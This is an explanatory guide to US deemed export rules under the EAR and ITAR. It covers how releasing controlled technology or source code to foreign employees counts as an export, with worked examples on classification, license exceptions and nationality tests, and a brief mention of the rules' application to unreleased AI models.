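# Deemed export rules: sharing controlled technology with foreign employees, and what they offer for access to unreleased AI models

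## What a deemed export is and where the rule came from

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US law treats that release as an export to the person's own country. Suppose an engineer from India works in San Jose on an H-1B visa. If the employer would need a government license to email a controlled chip design file to India, it also needs one to let the engineer read the file in San Jose.

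This result comes from two provisions in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs this part of export control. As the text stood in August 2026, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export, and it counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ordinary licensing rules for that country then apply. BIS's guidance, *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, confirms that an employer needs a license only if sending the same item to that country would require one. A British colleague might therefore be free to read a file that the Indian engineer can't read without a license.

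The rule exists because people take their knowledge with them when they leave the country. Few ways of passing on design know-how work better than a year spent working beside the people who have it, and customs officers can't search an engineer's memory the way they can search a crate of machine parts. The control therefore has to apply before the engineer learns the technology. An older version of the regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), still listed the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" among the ways of releasing technology.

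Citizenship stands in here for a prediction about where the knowledge will end up, and it is a rough stand-in, as official reviews of the rule have pointed out. An engineer who means to stay in California for life counts the same as one who has booked a flight home. The error runs the other way too. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security text, passing technology to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is no export at all, so a US citizen with plans to emigrate can read everything. (Taking the files along, or explaining them to a new employer overseas, would be an ordinary export.)

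Under the deemed export rule, a company may employ anyone with the right to work in the United States, and it may need a license only if the job requires controlled technology. The State Department office that runs the parallel regime for weapons similarly states, in a footnote to its licensing guidelines reproduced by the Export Law Blog, that its regulations impose no requirements on the recruitment, selection, employment, promotion or retention of a foreign person, and that federal law separately prohibits discrimination in hiring. In practice, licensing still affects hiring. The rule comes up most often in employment, according to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, and someone hired to do controlled design work cannot do much of it until the license arrives. Typical applicants are universities, research laboratories, biochemical firms, and companies in the medical and computer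 sectors.

### Two regimes and their agencies

Two sets of federal regulations contain a rule of this kind. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a note in a Berkeley law journal, describes the lines of authority.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods and dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and military, terrorist or police ones. BIS administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its Commerce Control List gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that determines which controls apply. Commercial AI falls under the EAR, as does most of what follows.

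The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other defense articles, along with the information needed to make and use them ("technical data"). The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, and the items they cover are on the US Munitions List. Items that the State Department exclusively controls fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). There are also a few narrower regimes, such as the Energy Department's controls on technology for producing special nuclear materials.

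The ITAR are stricter than the EAR about foreign employees in two ways. Under the EAR, whether the employer needs a license at all depends on the foreign employee's country, while a notice from the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls calls for an access authorization for every foreign employee whose duties require ITAR technical data. The two regimes also count countries differently. If an engineer was once a citizen of Iran and is now a citizen only of Canada, the EAR treat a release to that engineer as an export to Canada. Under the ITAR, in the May 2025 text on the regulations site CustomsMobile, it is an export to every country where the engineer has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, including Iran. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a State Department proposal to drop past citizenships from that test.

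### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from one long glossary, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*.

An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected individual under immigration law, a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. Foreign governments and companies not organized to do business in the United States are also foreign persons. A work visa does not change a person's status under the rule, so the engineer in San Jose is still a foreign person despite being authorized to do the job. Once the engineer gets a green card, opening the same file is no longer an export.

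Under the rules, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain, repair or refurbish an item. It includes the drawings for building a lathe, but not the lathe itself. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a remark in a meeting or a detail that a visitor notices by looking at a machine. Whether someone has released technology and whether it is controlled are separate questions. BIS has jurisdiction over a great deal of technology that needs no license for most destinations.

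Programmers write and read source code, which a compiler turns into object code that a machine can run. The deemed export definition covers source code but expressly excludes object code, so an employer can generally let a foreign employee run a finished program even if the employee is not allowed to see its source code.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the model's architecture and enough computing power, can run the model. They fit the older categories badly because people don't read them the way they read source code or a manual. The glossary's entry for model weights only points to one classification number, ECCN 4E091.

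A license is permission from BIS, or from DDTC for defense articles, for a particular export or other regulated activity. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which allow an exporter who meets the stated conditions to go ahead without applying for a license.

The same kind of sharing outside the United States is called a deemed reexport. If a firm in Toronto shows controlled US technology to an employee from Brazil, the law treats that as a further export, from Canada to Brazil.

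### How an interpretation became a statute

American export controls first covered weapons, then spread to commercial goods during the Second World War. According to Cremean, the commercial controls tightened during the Cold War to protect US technology from theft, and loosened afterwards as foreign competitors caught up. The United States also coordinated limits on strategic exports to controlled countries through CoCom, a committee of 17 mostly Western countries.

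Export controls covered technical information from early on, which raised the question of how to treat scientific research. A 1985 presidential directive, National Security Decision Directive 189, defined fundamental research as, roughly, work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Agencies later copied the definition into many regulations. Today's EAR does not cover information that arises from such research, which is why a university laboratory with many foreign graduate students can usually operate without licenses.

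The deemed export rule entered the EAR on March 22, 1994, nine days before CoCom disbanded. According to *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994), by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), the amendment codified a "longstanding interpretation" that releasing technical data or source code to a foreign national is an export to that person's home country, and brought the EAR into line with the ITAR. The bureau did not say when the interpretation began. The rule exempted permanent residents and protected individuals, and still does.

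In the bureau's view, the amendment imposed no new control, so the export statute did not require it to publish a proposal first. The bureau also invoked the exemption from public notice and comment for rules that involve military and foreign affairs. It prepared no analysis of the effect on small businesses, and predicted that the rule would reduce the public's paperwork. The rule, which affects the daily work of laboratories and engineering firms, therefore took effect on the day it was published, and no one outside government had a formal chance to object first.

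By the 2010s the EAR and the ITAR had been diverging for decades, often using different words for the same idea or the same word for different ones. The government had also moved many military items from the ITAR to the EAR, and many companies' transactions now fell under both. The next big revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), rewrote the core terms, including "export," "release," "technology" and "foreign person," to match the ITAR where possible. This time BIS had published a proposal a year earlier, and twenty-seven commenters warned that wording borrowed from the ITAR could bring advanced university courses under control. BIS agreed that the text could be read that way and went back to the old language.

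Two of the changes that took effect on September 1, 2016 matter for employers. The 1994 text referred to a foreign national's "home country or countries," which left it unclear which country counted for someone with more than one nationality. The new text uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, as BIS was already doing as a matter of policy. BIS also removed the clause about applying personal knowledge abroad from the definition of a release. That left inspection and the exchange of information, both of which an employer can at least observe.

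Until 2018 the deemed export rule existed only in regulation, and its legal basis was somewhat improvised. Congress had allowed the Export Administration Act, a temporary statute and one of the laws behind the 1994 rule, to lapse. BIS was keeping the EAR in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on the President's powers in a national emergency. ECRA, which became law on August 13, 2018, gave the regulations a permanent basis and put the deemed export into statute. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines "export" to include "the release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person in the United States.

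Congress had now written into law a definition that started as an agency's reading of its own rules, so a conversation in an office can be an export under the statute itself. The definition doesn't specify which country receives the export. The nationality test comes from the EAR, and BIS could change it by regulation. Congress also gave a general instruction to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy.

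### Why the rule bears on AI

The deemed export rule is one of the few US rules that decide who inside a private company may see an unclassified technology before the company has sold anything. It applies when an employee opens a file, whereas most technology regulation applies when a product is sold or used. This matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because an unreleased model and its weights may spend months inside the company, where foreign nationals are among the people working on them. For years, applying the rule to such models was mostly a theoretical possibility. Cremean found in 2025 that US controls on AI had concentrated on hardware and that the few controls on software were narrow. Then in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to cut foreign nationals off from two models made by Anthropic, the developer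 of Claude, and the order covered Anthropic's own employees.

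## Deciding whether technology is controlled and has been released

A company can share most of its information with any employee without a license. Before considering anyone's nationality, a compliance officer therefore asks whether the information is technology that the EAR control, and then whether anyone has released it. If the answer to either question is no, the company usually doesn't need a license. The definitions used in both questions come mostly from the 2016 rewrite of the EAR, in which BIS also explained, comment by comment, how it interprets them.

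### Finding the entry on the control list

According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, all technology in the United States falls under the EAR unless another agency has jurisdiction or one of a few exclusions applies. Falling under the EAR does not by itself mean that the technology needs a license. A license requirement usually starts with an entry on the Commerce Control List, and each entry has its own ECCN.

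The Bureau of Industry and Security's instructions for the list explain how to read the number. In 3E001, which covers a lot of chip-making know-how, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The E stands for technology. The other product groups are A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials and D for software. The next digit gives the highest-ranking reason for control, and 0 means national security. A 9 marks a control that the United States applies unilaterally, for example for anti-terrorism reasons. The remaining digits mostly distinguish one entry from another.

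Only groups D and E matter for deemed exports. Pathogens and machines are goods, so letting a foreign colleague work with a controlled pathogen or stand beside a controlled machine is not a deemed export, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reminds biologists.

The officer still has to classify the product before turning to group E, because most technology entries are defined by reference to hardware. According to Base, a site that republishes the control list, 3E001 covers technology for the "development" or "production" of items in groups 3A, 3B and 3C, with many exceptions. Product entries often depend on numerical thresholds. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the entry for advanced chips (3A090) covers, among others, any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4800 or more. The entry for electronic test equipment covers network analyzers that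 operate above 110 GHz. Each entry also lists the license exceptions that might apply and the reasons for control, which the officer then looks up in a chart of countries.

If technology falls under the EAR but no entry describes it, it is classified as EAR99 and generally needs no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe an exception involving an Indian executive on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the US government restricts. Because the executive still works for that organization, the host company needs a license to share any technology under the EAR with them, even technology that could be exported to India without one.

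### The word "required"

Making a controlled product takes thousands of documents, and most of them would be just as useful for making an uncontrolled one. The control list deals with this through the word "required", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in the 2016 rule as only the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance level, characteristic or function.

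The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a product that the list controls if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Production technologies A, B and C together get the product to 399 MHz at most, and adding D and E gets it to 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, so a foreign engineer could work on A, B and C without receiving technology that the entry controls, even though the company uses all three to make the controlled product. D and E stay controlled even when the company uses them for a slower product, under a general note to the list that BIS quotes in its FAQs.

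The same reasoning applies when a company modifies a product. If it adapts a civil aircraft switch for military aircraft, the Bureau of Industry and Security would classify the know-how common to both switches as civil technology (9E991) and only the additional know-how as military (9E610). The test is stricter where an entry sets no numerical threshold. For military aircraft, the controlled characteristic is being "for military use", so any technology unique to making an aircraft military is "required", even if it is trivial.

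In 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a definition of "peculiarly responsible". Technology used in making a controlled item would have qualified unless it met one of several exceptions, such as being identical to information already used for an uncontrolled product. Twelve commenters objected that the definition was confusing and dramatically widened the controls, and BIS agreed and dropped it. Deciding which know-how takes a product over the control threshold therefore remains an engineering judgment, which a compliance officer can rarely make without help from someone who designed the product.

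### Development, production and use

Most technology entries cover one or more of three activities, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines in its guidance. "Development" is everything before serial production, including design research, prototypes and layouts. "Production" covers all stages of manufacture, from product engineering to quality assurance. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

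Because that last definition joins its six activities with "and", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that an entry for "use" technology covers information only if all six are present. Laboratory researchers typically operate, maintain and perhaps repair a controlled fermentor, but they don't overhaul or refurbish it. Teaching them to run it therefore releases no "use" technology, and neither does training a foreign customer on a machine the customer has bought. When a commenter asked BIS to write the six-activity policy into the regulation, BIS replied in 2016 that the word "and" already made the requirement clear.

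The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives no rationale for the policy in the 2016 rule, but one of its rules of thumb suggests one. Information is likely EAR99, BIS says, if it doesn't help anyone improve the equipment's design or replicate it. Knowing which buttons to press reveals little about how to build a machine, while someone who can also overhaul and refurbish it presumably knows its internal workings well.

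Many entries are exceptions to the six-activity rule because they name single activities, joined by "or". Under those entries, know-how about installation or repair alone can be enough. Three commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to remove the separate listing of activities or confine it to the "600 series", the entries for military items, but BIS refused. The general definition of "technology" also joins the activities with "or", so an operating manual that no "use" entry covers still falls under the EAR, as EAR99.

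### Published information and fundamental research

Some information is outside the EAR, so nobody has to classify it. This includes the contents of patents, what a university teaches in its catalog courses, and "non-proprietary system descriptions". The exclusions that matter most to a company are published information and fundamental research.

Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) 2016 text, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that an author sends to journal editors, reviewers or foreign co-authors, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. One commenter called website posting a "loophole" because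 the site might be obscure and the text sets no minimum time for the material to stay up, and another warned of intentional abuse. BIS nonetheless confirmed that anything published in one of these ways is outside the EAR, so a company can generally remove its own unclassified technology from EAR control by publishing it.

The rule is less clear about leaks. A commenter noted that the definition of "published" doesn't seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and said only that other laws and regulations deal with such cases. A compliance officer whose company's designs have been leaked to a public forum would be unwise to treat them as published.

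Some material stays under the EAR even when it has genuinely been published. Most published encryption source code is still covered in electronic form, though not in a printed book. Under the 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, files posted online are also still covered if they are ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun or its frame.

As a quick first check, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested asking whether the owner would readily share the technology with competitors. BIS called this "a fairly reliable test" of whether the EAR apply. It was discussing system descriptions, but the question also works well for most of what a company stores on its servers.

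Research counts as fundamental under section 734.8 only if scientists ordinarily publish and share such work and the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research at a corporate laboratory can qualify, because the 2016 rule stopped distinguishing research by the type of institution conducting it. The exclusion covers software as well as technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed to cover only technology, but thirty-two commenters objected, some arguing that researchers can write up their findings in computer language as easily as in prose.

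Most corporate research fails this test because the company never meant to publish it. Researchers can let someone review their paper before publication and still pass if the review is only to protect patent rights and the delay is temporary, or if a sponsor is only checking that the paper doesn't disclose proprietary information the sponsor supplied. The Bureau of Industry and Security told universities in its 2012 FAQs that a contract letting the sponsor choose which results are published makes the research proprietary, and that controlled "development" technology arising from it needs a license. The exclusion also doesn't cover what goes into the research, so proprietary data that a company lends to a university under a non-disclosure agreement stays under the EAR even if the findings are open.

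Technology can also change status without any change to its content. Under a note to section 734.8 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2016 rule, research results become subject to the EAR once the researcher or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. Suppose a team plans to publish a new etching method, and foreign colleagues have been reading the drafts. If management then decides to keep the method as a trade secret, and an entry on the control list covers it, sharing the next draft with those colleagues may require a license. Results can also stop being subject to the EAR once all the restrictions are lifted.

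### What counts as a release

If the technology is controlled, the next question is whether it has reached a foreign person. The deemed export definition, in section 734.13(a)(2), covers releasing technology or "otherwise transferring" it. One commenter found the phrase confusing, but the Bureau of Industry and Security kept it because it regards releases as only one kind of transfer. In practice, most questions about employees depend on whether there has been a "release", which section 734.15 defines.

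**Inspection.** Paragraph (a)(1) covers "visual or other inspection" by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code. "Other" includes hearing and touch. The requirement that inspection reveal the technology narrowed the earlier standard. In its 2012 FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that technology is released when it is "available to foreign nationals for visual inspection", which could include an unopened binder on a shelf.

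In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that seeing an item briefly "is not necessarily sufficient" to release the technology for developing or producing it. A visitor may walk past a machine without learning how to build it, and much of what the visitor sees may not be controlled technology. BIS also did not treat "theoretical or potential access" as a release. If an employee could open a folder but never has, its contents have not been released to that employee. A company that discovers a badly configured folder therefore needs to find out who opened it, usually far fewer people than had access.

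The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this reassurance in its explanation of the rule, but not in the regulation itself. Three commenters asked for wording to make clear that an inspection must "actually" reveal technology. BIS replied that the intent was clear and that more words would only complicate the text. Lawyers still rely on the explanation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites it in arguing that sending prompts to an AI model releases nothing.

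How much the viewer has to understand is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed to describe technology as including information "gleaned" through visual inspection. A commenter objected that what people glean depends on their ability, which nobody can know or measure, and BIS changed the word to "revealed". On that reading, showing someone a controlled design file is a release whether that person is a receptionist or a design engineer. Yet in the same document BIS argued that seeing equipment doesn't necessarily mean that the viewer "is able to glean any technology from it". It is probably safest to ignore the viewer's expertise for documents and to consider it, if at all, only for machines.

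**Exchange.** Paragraph (a)(2) covers oral or written exchanges of technology or source code with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad. The 2014 Code of Federal Regulations mentioned only oral exchanges. Meetings, emails and chat messages all count if the content is controlled technology. General talk about a project isn't a release, even if the project is secret.

**Passwords and keys.** Under paragraph (b), anyone who causes a release, to themselves or to another person, needs the same authorization they would need to export the technology to the recipient. This applies whether they cause the release by using "access information" or by some other means. Access information is anything that opens encrypted technology or software in readable form, such as a decryption key, network access code or password. The regulations site CustomsMobile still showed the same wording in February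 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote this paragraph partly to settle who is to blame when someone breaks into a database. In its view, the hacker caused the release and the company that stored the technology did not, unless the company conspired with the hacker or knew what the hacker was going to do. But the paragraph also applies to ordinary users and does not require knowledge, so an employee who logs in and opens a mislabeled file can violate the EAR without knowing that the file holds controlled technology.

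Someone who only hands over a password gets more lenient treatment. Under section 734.19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires authorization for passing on access information only if the person passing it on has "knowledge" that this will result in an unauthorized release. BIS first proposed treating the transfer of a key as an export in its own right, but changed its approach after commenters worried that keys would become controlled items separate from the data they unlock, and very difficult to manage.

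### Source code, object code and encrypted storage

Distinguishing source code from object code makes sense if the concern is what a colleague can learn, because source code shows a programmer how the program works, while object code is practically unreadable. A programmer can reconstruct source code from object code, but the Harvard Law Review essay describes the process as "challenging and inefficient", and the deemed export definition does not account for it.

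The exemption for object code applies only to deemed exports. If the control list covers a compiled program, emailing it to India is still an export and may need a license. Encryption source code has its own, looser definition of export. Under section 734.17 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, giving it to someone inside the United States counts as an export only if the recipient is an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country.

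The 2016 rule also addressed cloud storage, where a company's files can pass through servers in several countries without anyone at the company choosing the route. Under section 734.18(a)(5), sending, taking or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if the data has end-to-end encryption. The encryption must comply with FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for cryptographic modules, or be at least as effective. The company also must not intentionally store the data in Russia or in a country in Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Data passing through those countries over the internet doesn't count as stored there.

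The final definition of "end-to-end" encryption lets companies decrypt and re-encrypt data inside their own security boundary, as long as the boundary stays within one country and no third party gets the means of decryption. The data must therefore be encrypted before it crosses any border. The Bureau of Industry and Security had first proposed that nobody could decrypt the data between sender and recipient, but companies replied that their systems routinely decrypt and re-encrypt it, for instance when connecting to a private network.

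Paragraph (c) is the useful part for a company with foreign staff. Under it, the ability to access technology in encrypted form is not a release. A foreign systems administrator who has no key can therefore back up a server full of encrypted designs without receiving any of them. A foreign colleague who has the key, however, receives the technology on opening the file.

### Four files on a shared drive

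Suppose a company in San Jose makes a wafer-handling system, which moves silicon wafers between process chambers in a vacuum. An older copy of the control list, Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, puts such a system under 3B001.e if it is designed to connect more than two functionally different process tools of listed types into an integrated vacuum system. The company's machine connects four such tools, so it is controlled. The company's shared drive holds a marketing sheet, an operating manual, a process recipe and the source code of the control program. The company has just given drive access to an engineer from India who works there on an H-1B visa.

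The company hands out the marketing sheet at trade shows, so the sheet is published and outside the EAR. Even an unpublished draft would probably be outside if it described the machine only in general terms, because information is "technology" only if it is needed to develop, make or use an item.

The operating manual goes to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so it isn't published. It explains how to run the machine and do routine maintenance. The 3E001 heading on Base covers development and production technology for this kind of machine and does not mention "use", so the manual is probably EAR99. The manual for a less advanced machine might be more tightly controlled, because Base's *ECCN 3E991* covers "use" technology for lower-tier chip-making equipment, though only for anti-terrorism reasons and only if the manual covers all six "use" activities. The compliance officer should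 still check the appendices. Any appendix with drawings that would let a reader build the vacuum interface for the third and fourth chambers is "required" technology under 3E001, and the company should take it out of the manual.

The process recipe lists the temperatures, gas flows and timings for making a transistor. It is technology for producing chips, so its classification depends on the chip, not on the machine the company sells. Suppose this recipe is for gate-all-around transistors, an advanced design in which the gate surrounds the channel. The entry for that process technology is 3E905, as reproduced by Base. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added new controls on advanced technologies, including a "limited number" of deemed export requirements in chip development or production. 3E905 does not cover the physical layout file of a chip design, so a customer's layout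 on the same drive would need its own classification. A recipe for ordinary older chips might be classified only as 3E991 or EAR99.

The control program is software, so it belongs in group D. Base's *ECCN 3D002* covers software "specially designed" for the use of equipment under 3B001.a to .f, which includes the wafer handler. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, software can qualify simply by being for use in or with a listed item, and code written to run this one machine fits that description well. The six-activity rule may not exempt the program, because BIS states that policy for entries that describe technology, and 3D002 describes software.

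| File | Classification | When the engineer receives a release |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing sheet | Outside the EAR | Never |
| Operating manual | Probably EAR99 | On reading it, normally with no license needed |
| Process recipe | 3E905 | On opening it, seeing it on a shared screen or hearing its contents |
| Control program, source code | 3D002 | On opening the readable code |
| Control program, object code | 3D002 | Never, by running it in the United States |

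Giving the engineer access to the drive releases none of these files. Copying an encrypted archive of the source code to a laptop doesn't release the code either, if the engineer has no key. If a colleague puts the recipe on screen in a meeting, it is released once the engineer can read the numbers. A glimpse from the corridor probably isn't enough. If the engineer then logs in and opens the source code, the engineer has caused that release under paragraph (b), even if no one had explained that the code was controlled. A project lead who supplied the password is also responsible if the lead knew that the engineer would use it to open the code without a required license. Whether either release needs a license depends on how the rules for those two entries treat India.

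## Deciding which employees need a license, and applying for one

After classifying a file, a compliance officer has to decide who may open it. This means working out which country the law assigns to each employee, whether sending the technology to that country needs a license, and whether a license exception makes an application unnecessary. The process may take a few minutes for the Indian engineer in San Jose, but for a Chinese colleague it often ends in an application to BIS and a wait of months.

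### Which country counts

Under the EAR, a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines their nationality for licensing purposes, wherever they receive the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. The Bureau treats that person as British whether they receive the technology in London, on a visit to Germany or in the United States, as long as they keep their UK status. The same applies to an Indian citizen who becomes a British citizen, even if they also keep their Indian passport.

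The same wording can also count against someone, since a German engineer who became a permanent resident of China last year is treated as Chinese. Country of birth doesn't affect the result. BIS dropped the idea of using it in 2006, though it still asks for place of birth in an application.

If an employee's status is unclear, the employer can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on where the person has stronger ties, based on family, profession, finances and employment. BIS's example of an unclear case is someone who may be involved with a missile or nuclear program, so a recent British passport does not always settle the question.

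Under the ITAR, which also count older citizenships, the Indian with UK residency is both Indian and British, and a Canadian who used to be a Chinese citizen is both Canadian and Chinese. That can rule the Canadian out of a job with technical data, because the State Department's policy is to deny exports of defense articles to China. The department's proposal to stop counting past citizenships would bring the two tests closer together.

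### Reading the Country Chart

Most reasons for control in a control list entry correspond to a column of the Commerce Country Chart, a table with a row for every country. An X where the row and column meet means an export to that country needs a license.

The production know-how for the San Jose company's wafer-handling system (3E001) and the system's control program (3D002) both come under the column NS 1, for national security. Every country except Canada has an X in that column, so a Canadian engineer can read both files straight away, while Indian, German and Chinese engineers need a license or an exception.

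The chart doesn't cover every entry. It leaves out 3E905, which covers the gate-all-around recipe on the company's shared drive and has its own worldwide license requirement. BIS created 3E905 in a 2024 rule that also added deemed export requirements for quantum computing. That rule has separate provisions for foreign employees, which the officer has to read before letting the Indian engineer open the recipe.

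A few people need a license even for EAR99 technology. BIS guidance from 2006 lists Cuban nationals and people the United States has designated as global terrorists. The Treasury Department separately requires licenses for some releases to Iranians. An employer also needs a license if it knows the recipient intends to use the technology for missiles or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

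### Exceptions for partner countries, and the gap for China

Even when the chart shows an X, the employer often doesn't need to apply for a license, because a license exception applies. Across all kinds of export, $18.2 billion went out under an exception in fiscal year 2023 and $8.5 billion under a license, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

Employers mostly rely on two license exceptions for foreign employees. Technology and Software under Restriction (TSR), in section 740.6 of the EAR, applies where national security is the only reason for the license requirement and the control list entry allows the exception. It covers nationals of the countries in Country Group B, a long list that includes Germany, the United Kingdom and India. Before releasing the technology, the employer must get a written assurance that the employee won't pass it on to nationals of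 certain other countries, including China and Russia.

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), in section 740.20, covers more reasons for control but fewer countries. The main country group, A:5, is mostly close US partners such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and has included India since 2018. For a release inside one country, the employer has to tell the employee that the EAR limit further disclosure, or have the employee sign an agreement saying so. Either exception would let the Indian engineer read the control program's source code without anyone applying to BIS.

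Membership of these groups depends on foreign policy and can change quickly. On July 10, 2026, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that it would move the United Arab Emirates into group A:5 in recognition of its status as a US defense partner. The announcement offers license-free exports to the UAE government and approved companies, so an employer should check the terms before relying on the change for an Emirati engineer.

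Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. China is in neither Country Group B nor A:5. It is in D:1, for countries that raise national security concerns, and D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo. TSR and STA both rely on the recipient's promise or on notice of the rules. That is probably enough when the recipient's home government cooperates on export control, but with China, BIS is worried about the technology reaching the government itself.

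A license exception called CIV used to cover civilian users in countries such as China, but BIS had to review each foreign national before an employer could release technology under it. BIS abolished CIV in June 2020, saying that civilian and military technology in those countries had become too hard to separate. A narrower exception still lets a US company share encryption source code and technology with its own employees, including Chinese employees, for internal use.

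One large exemption for Chinese nationals covers some of the most sensitive chip technology. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and related software and technology, with a presumption that it would deny license applications. It left out deemed exports. *Management Alert* (Scott 2023), a memorandum from the Commerce Department's inspector general, reports that US companies therefore need no license under these controls to share the technology with Chinese nationals in the United States.

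BIS made this choice after discussions with the National Security Council and with clearance from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. A follow-up audit, *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024), reports that officials judged the security benefits of access to foreign talent to outweigh the risk that Chinese nationals working in the United States would unlawfully transfer the technology to China. BIS then asked for public comments, most of which supported the exemption. Commenters warned that a license requirement would interfere with recruitment and force companies to remove experienced staff, and BIS kept the exemption.

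A Chinese engineer in San Jose needs a license to read production drawings for a wafer-handling system, but may not need one to work on some of the technology behind advanced AI chips. The exemption applies only to the controls that BIS added under that provision, so the officer still has to check whether the entry lists other reasons for control. Taking the same technology to China is still an ordinary export that needs a license.

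### Employees outside the United States

The San Jose company may also share its technology with a subsidiary or manufacturer abroad. If that firm shows the technology to an employee from a third country, the release is a deemed reexport, and the firm may need a license.

Under section 734.20 of the EAR, many foreign firms that are authorized to have a technology can share it with foreign employees without a separate license. No further conditions apply if the employee's own country could receive the technology without a license or under a license exception. The firm can also share the technology with permanent employees who are nationals only of countries in Country Group A:5, as long as the release happens in one of those countries or the United States. For permanent employees from elsewhere, the firm needs effective procedures to prevent diversion. It can rely on a security clearance from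 the host government, or it can have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo.

BIS took the last of these options from the ITAR. The State Department had long required foreign licensees to report their employees' nationalities and get separate approval for many of them, which caused friction with allies over privacy and human rights. In *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), the department created section 126.18 as an alternative for employers that could not use the existing exemption for employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland.

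Section 126.18 applies to unclassified defense articles, including technical data, and to regular employees of an approved foreign company, government body or international organization. As it stood in June 2026 in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, the employer can require a security clearance from its own government, or it can screen employees and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The screening looks for substantive contacts with countries that section 126.1 restricts. These include:

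- regular travel to such a country, or a home there;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- business relationships with people from the country, or a salary or other regular payments from it;
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it, or any other act that suggests a risk of diversion.

Under the section, nationality alone does not bar anyone from access. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted group of countries, which includes China and Iran, the State Department presumes a risk of diversion unless DDTC decides otherwise. The employer must keep its screening records for five years and show them to DDTC on request.

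This kind of test can catch people whom a passport check would miss, such as a lifelong Canadian who is paid by a Chinese institute. It also gives a Chinese citizen who has lived in Toronto for twenty years some chance of passing, though that chance may be small. Read literally, "continuing contact" with nationals of China includes a weekly phone call to one's parents, so the test can still exclude people indirectly because of their nationality. It also requires the employer to ask about travel, money and relationships.

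Neither section helps a US company with its own staff in the United States. A Chinese engineer at an authorized firm in Munich could qualify for access by passing the screening, if the terms of the firm's authorization allow it. The same engineer in San Jose would need a license to see the same document, regardless of their contacts.

### Five employees and one assembly procedure

Suppose the San Jose company has a written procedure for assembling and aligning the vacuum interface of its wafer-handling system. The procedure is production technology under 3E001, and five employees want to read it. Suppose also that the company's defense business has a similar procedure that counts as ITAR technical data.

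| Employee | EAR procedure | ITAR procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Export to China. License needed, with no exception. | Export to China. Authorization needed, and the policy is to deny it. |
| Indian citizen who later became a UK permanent resident | Export to the UK. No application if the employer meets the terms of TSR or STA. | Export to both India and the UK. Authorization needed. |
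| German citizen | Export to Germany. No application if the employer meets the terms of TSR or STA. | Export to Germany. Authorization needed. |
| Green card holder born in Iran | No export | No export |
| Russian granted asylum | No export | No export |

US employers can't use section 126.18 of the ITAR, so its generous terms for nationals of NATO countries don't help the German employee.

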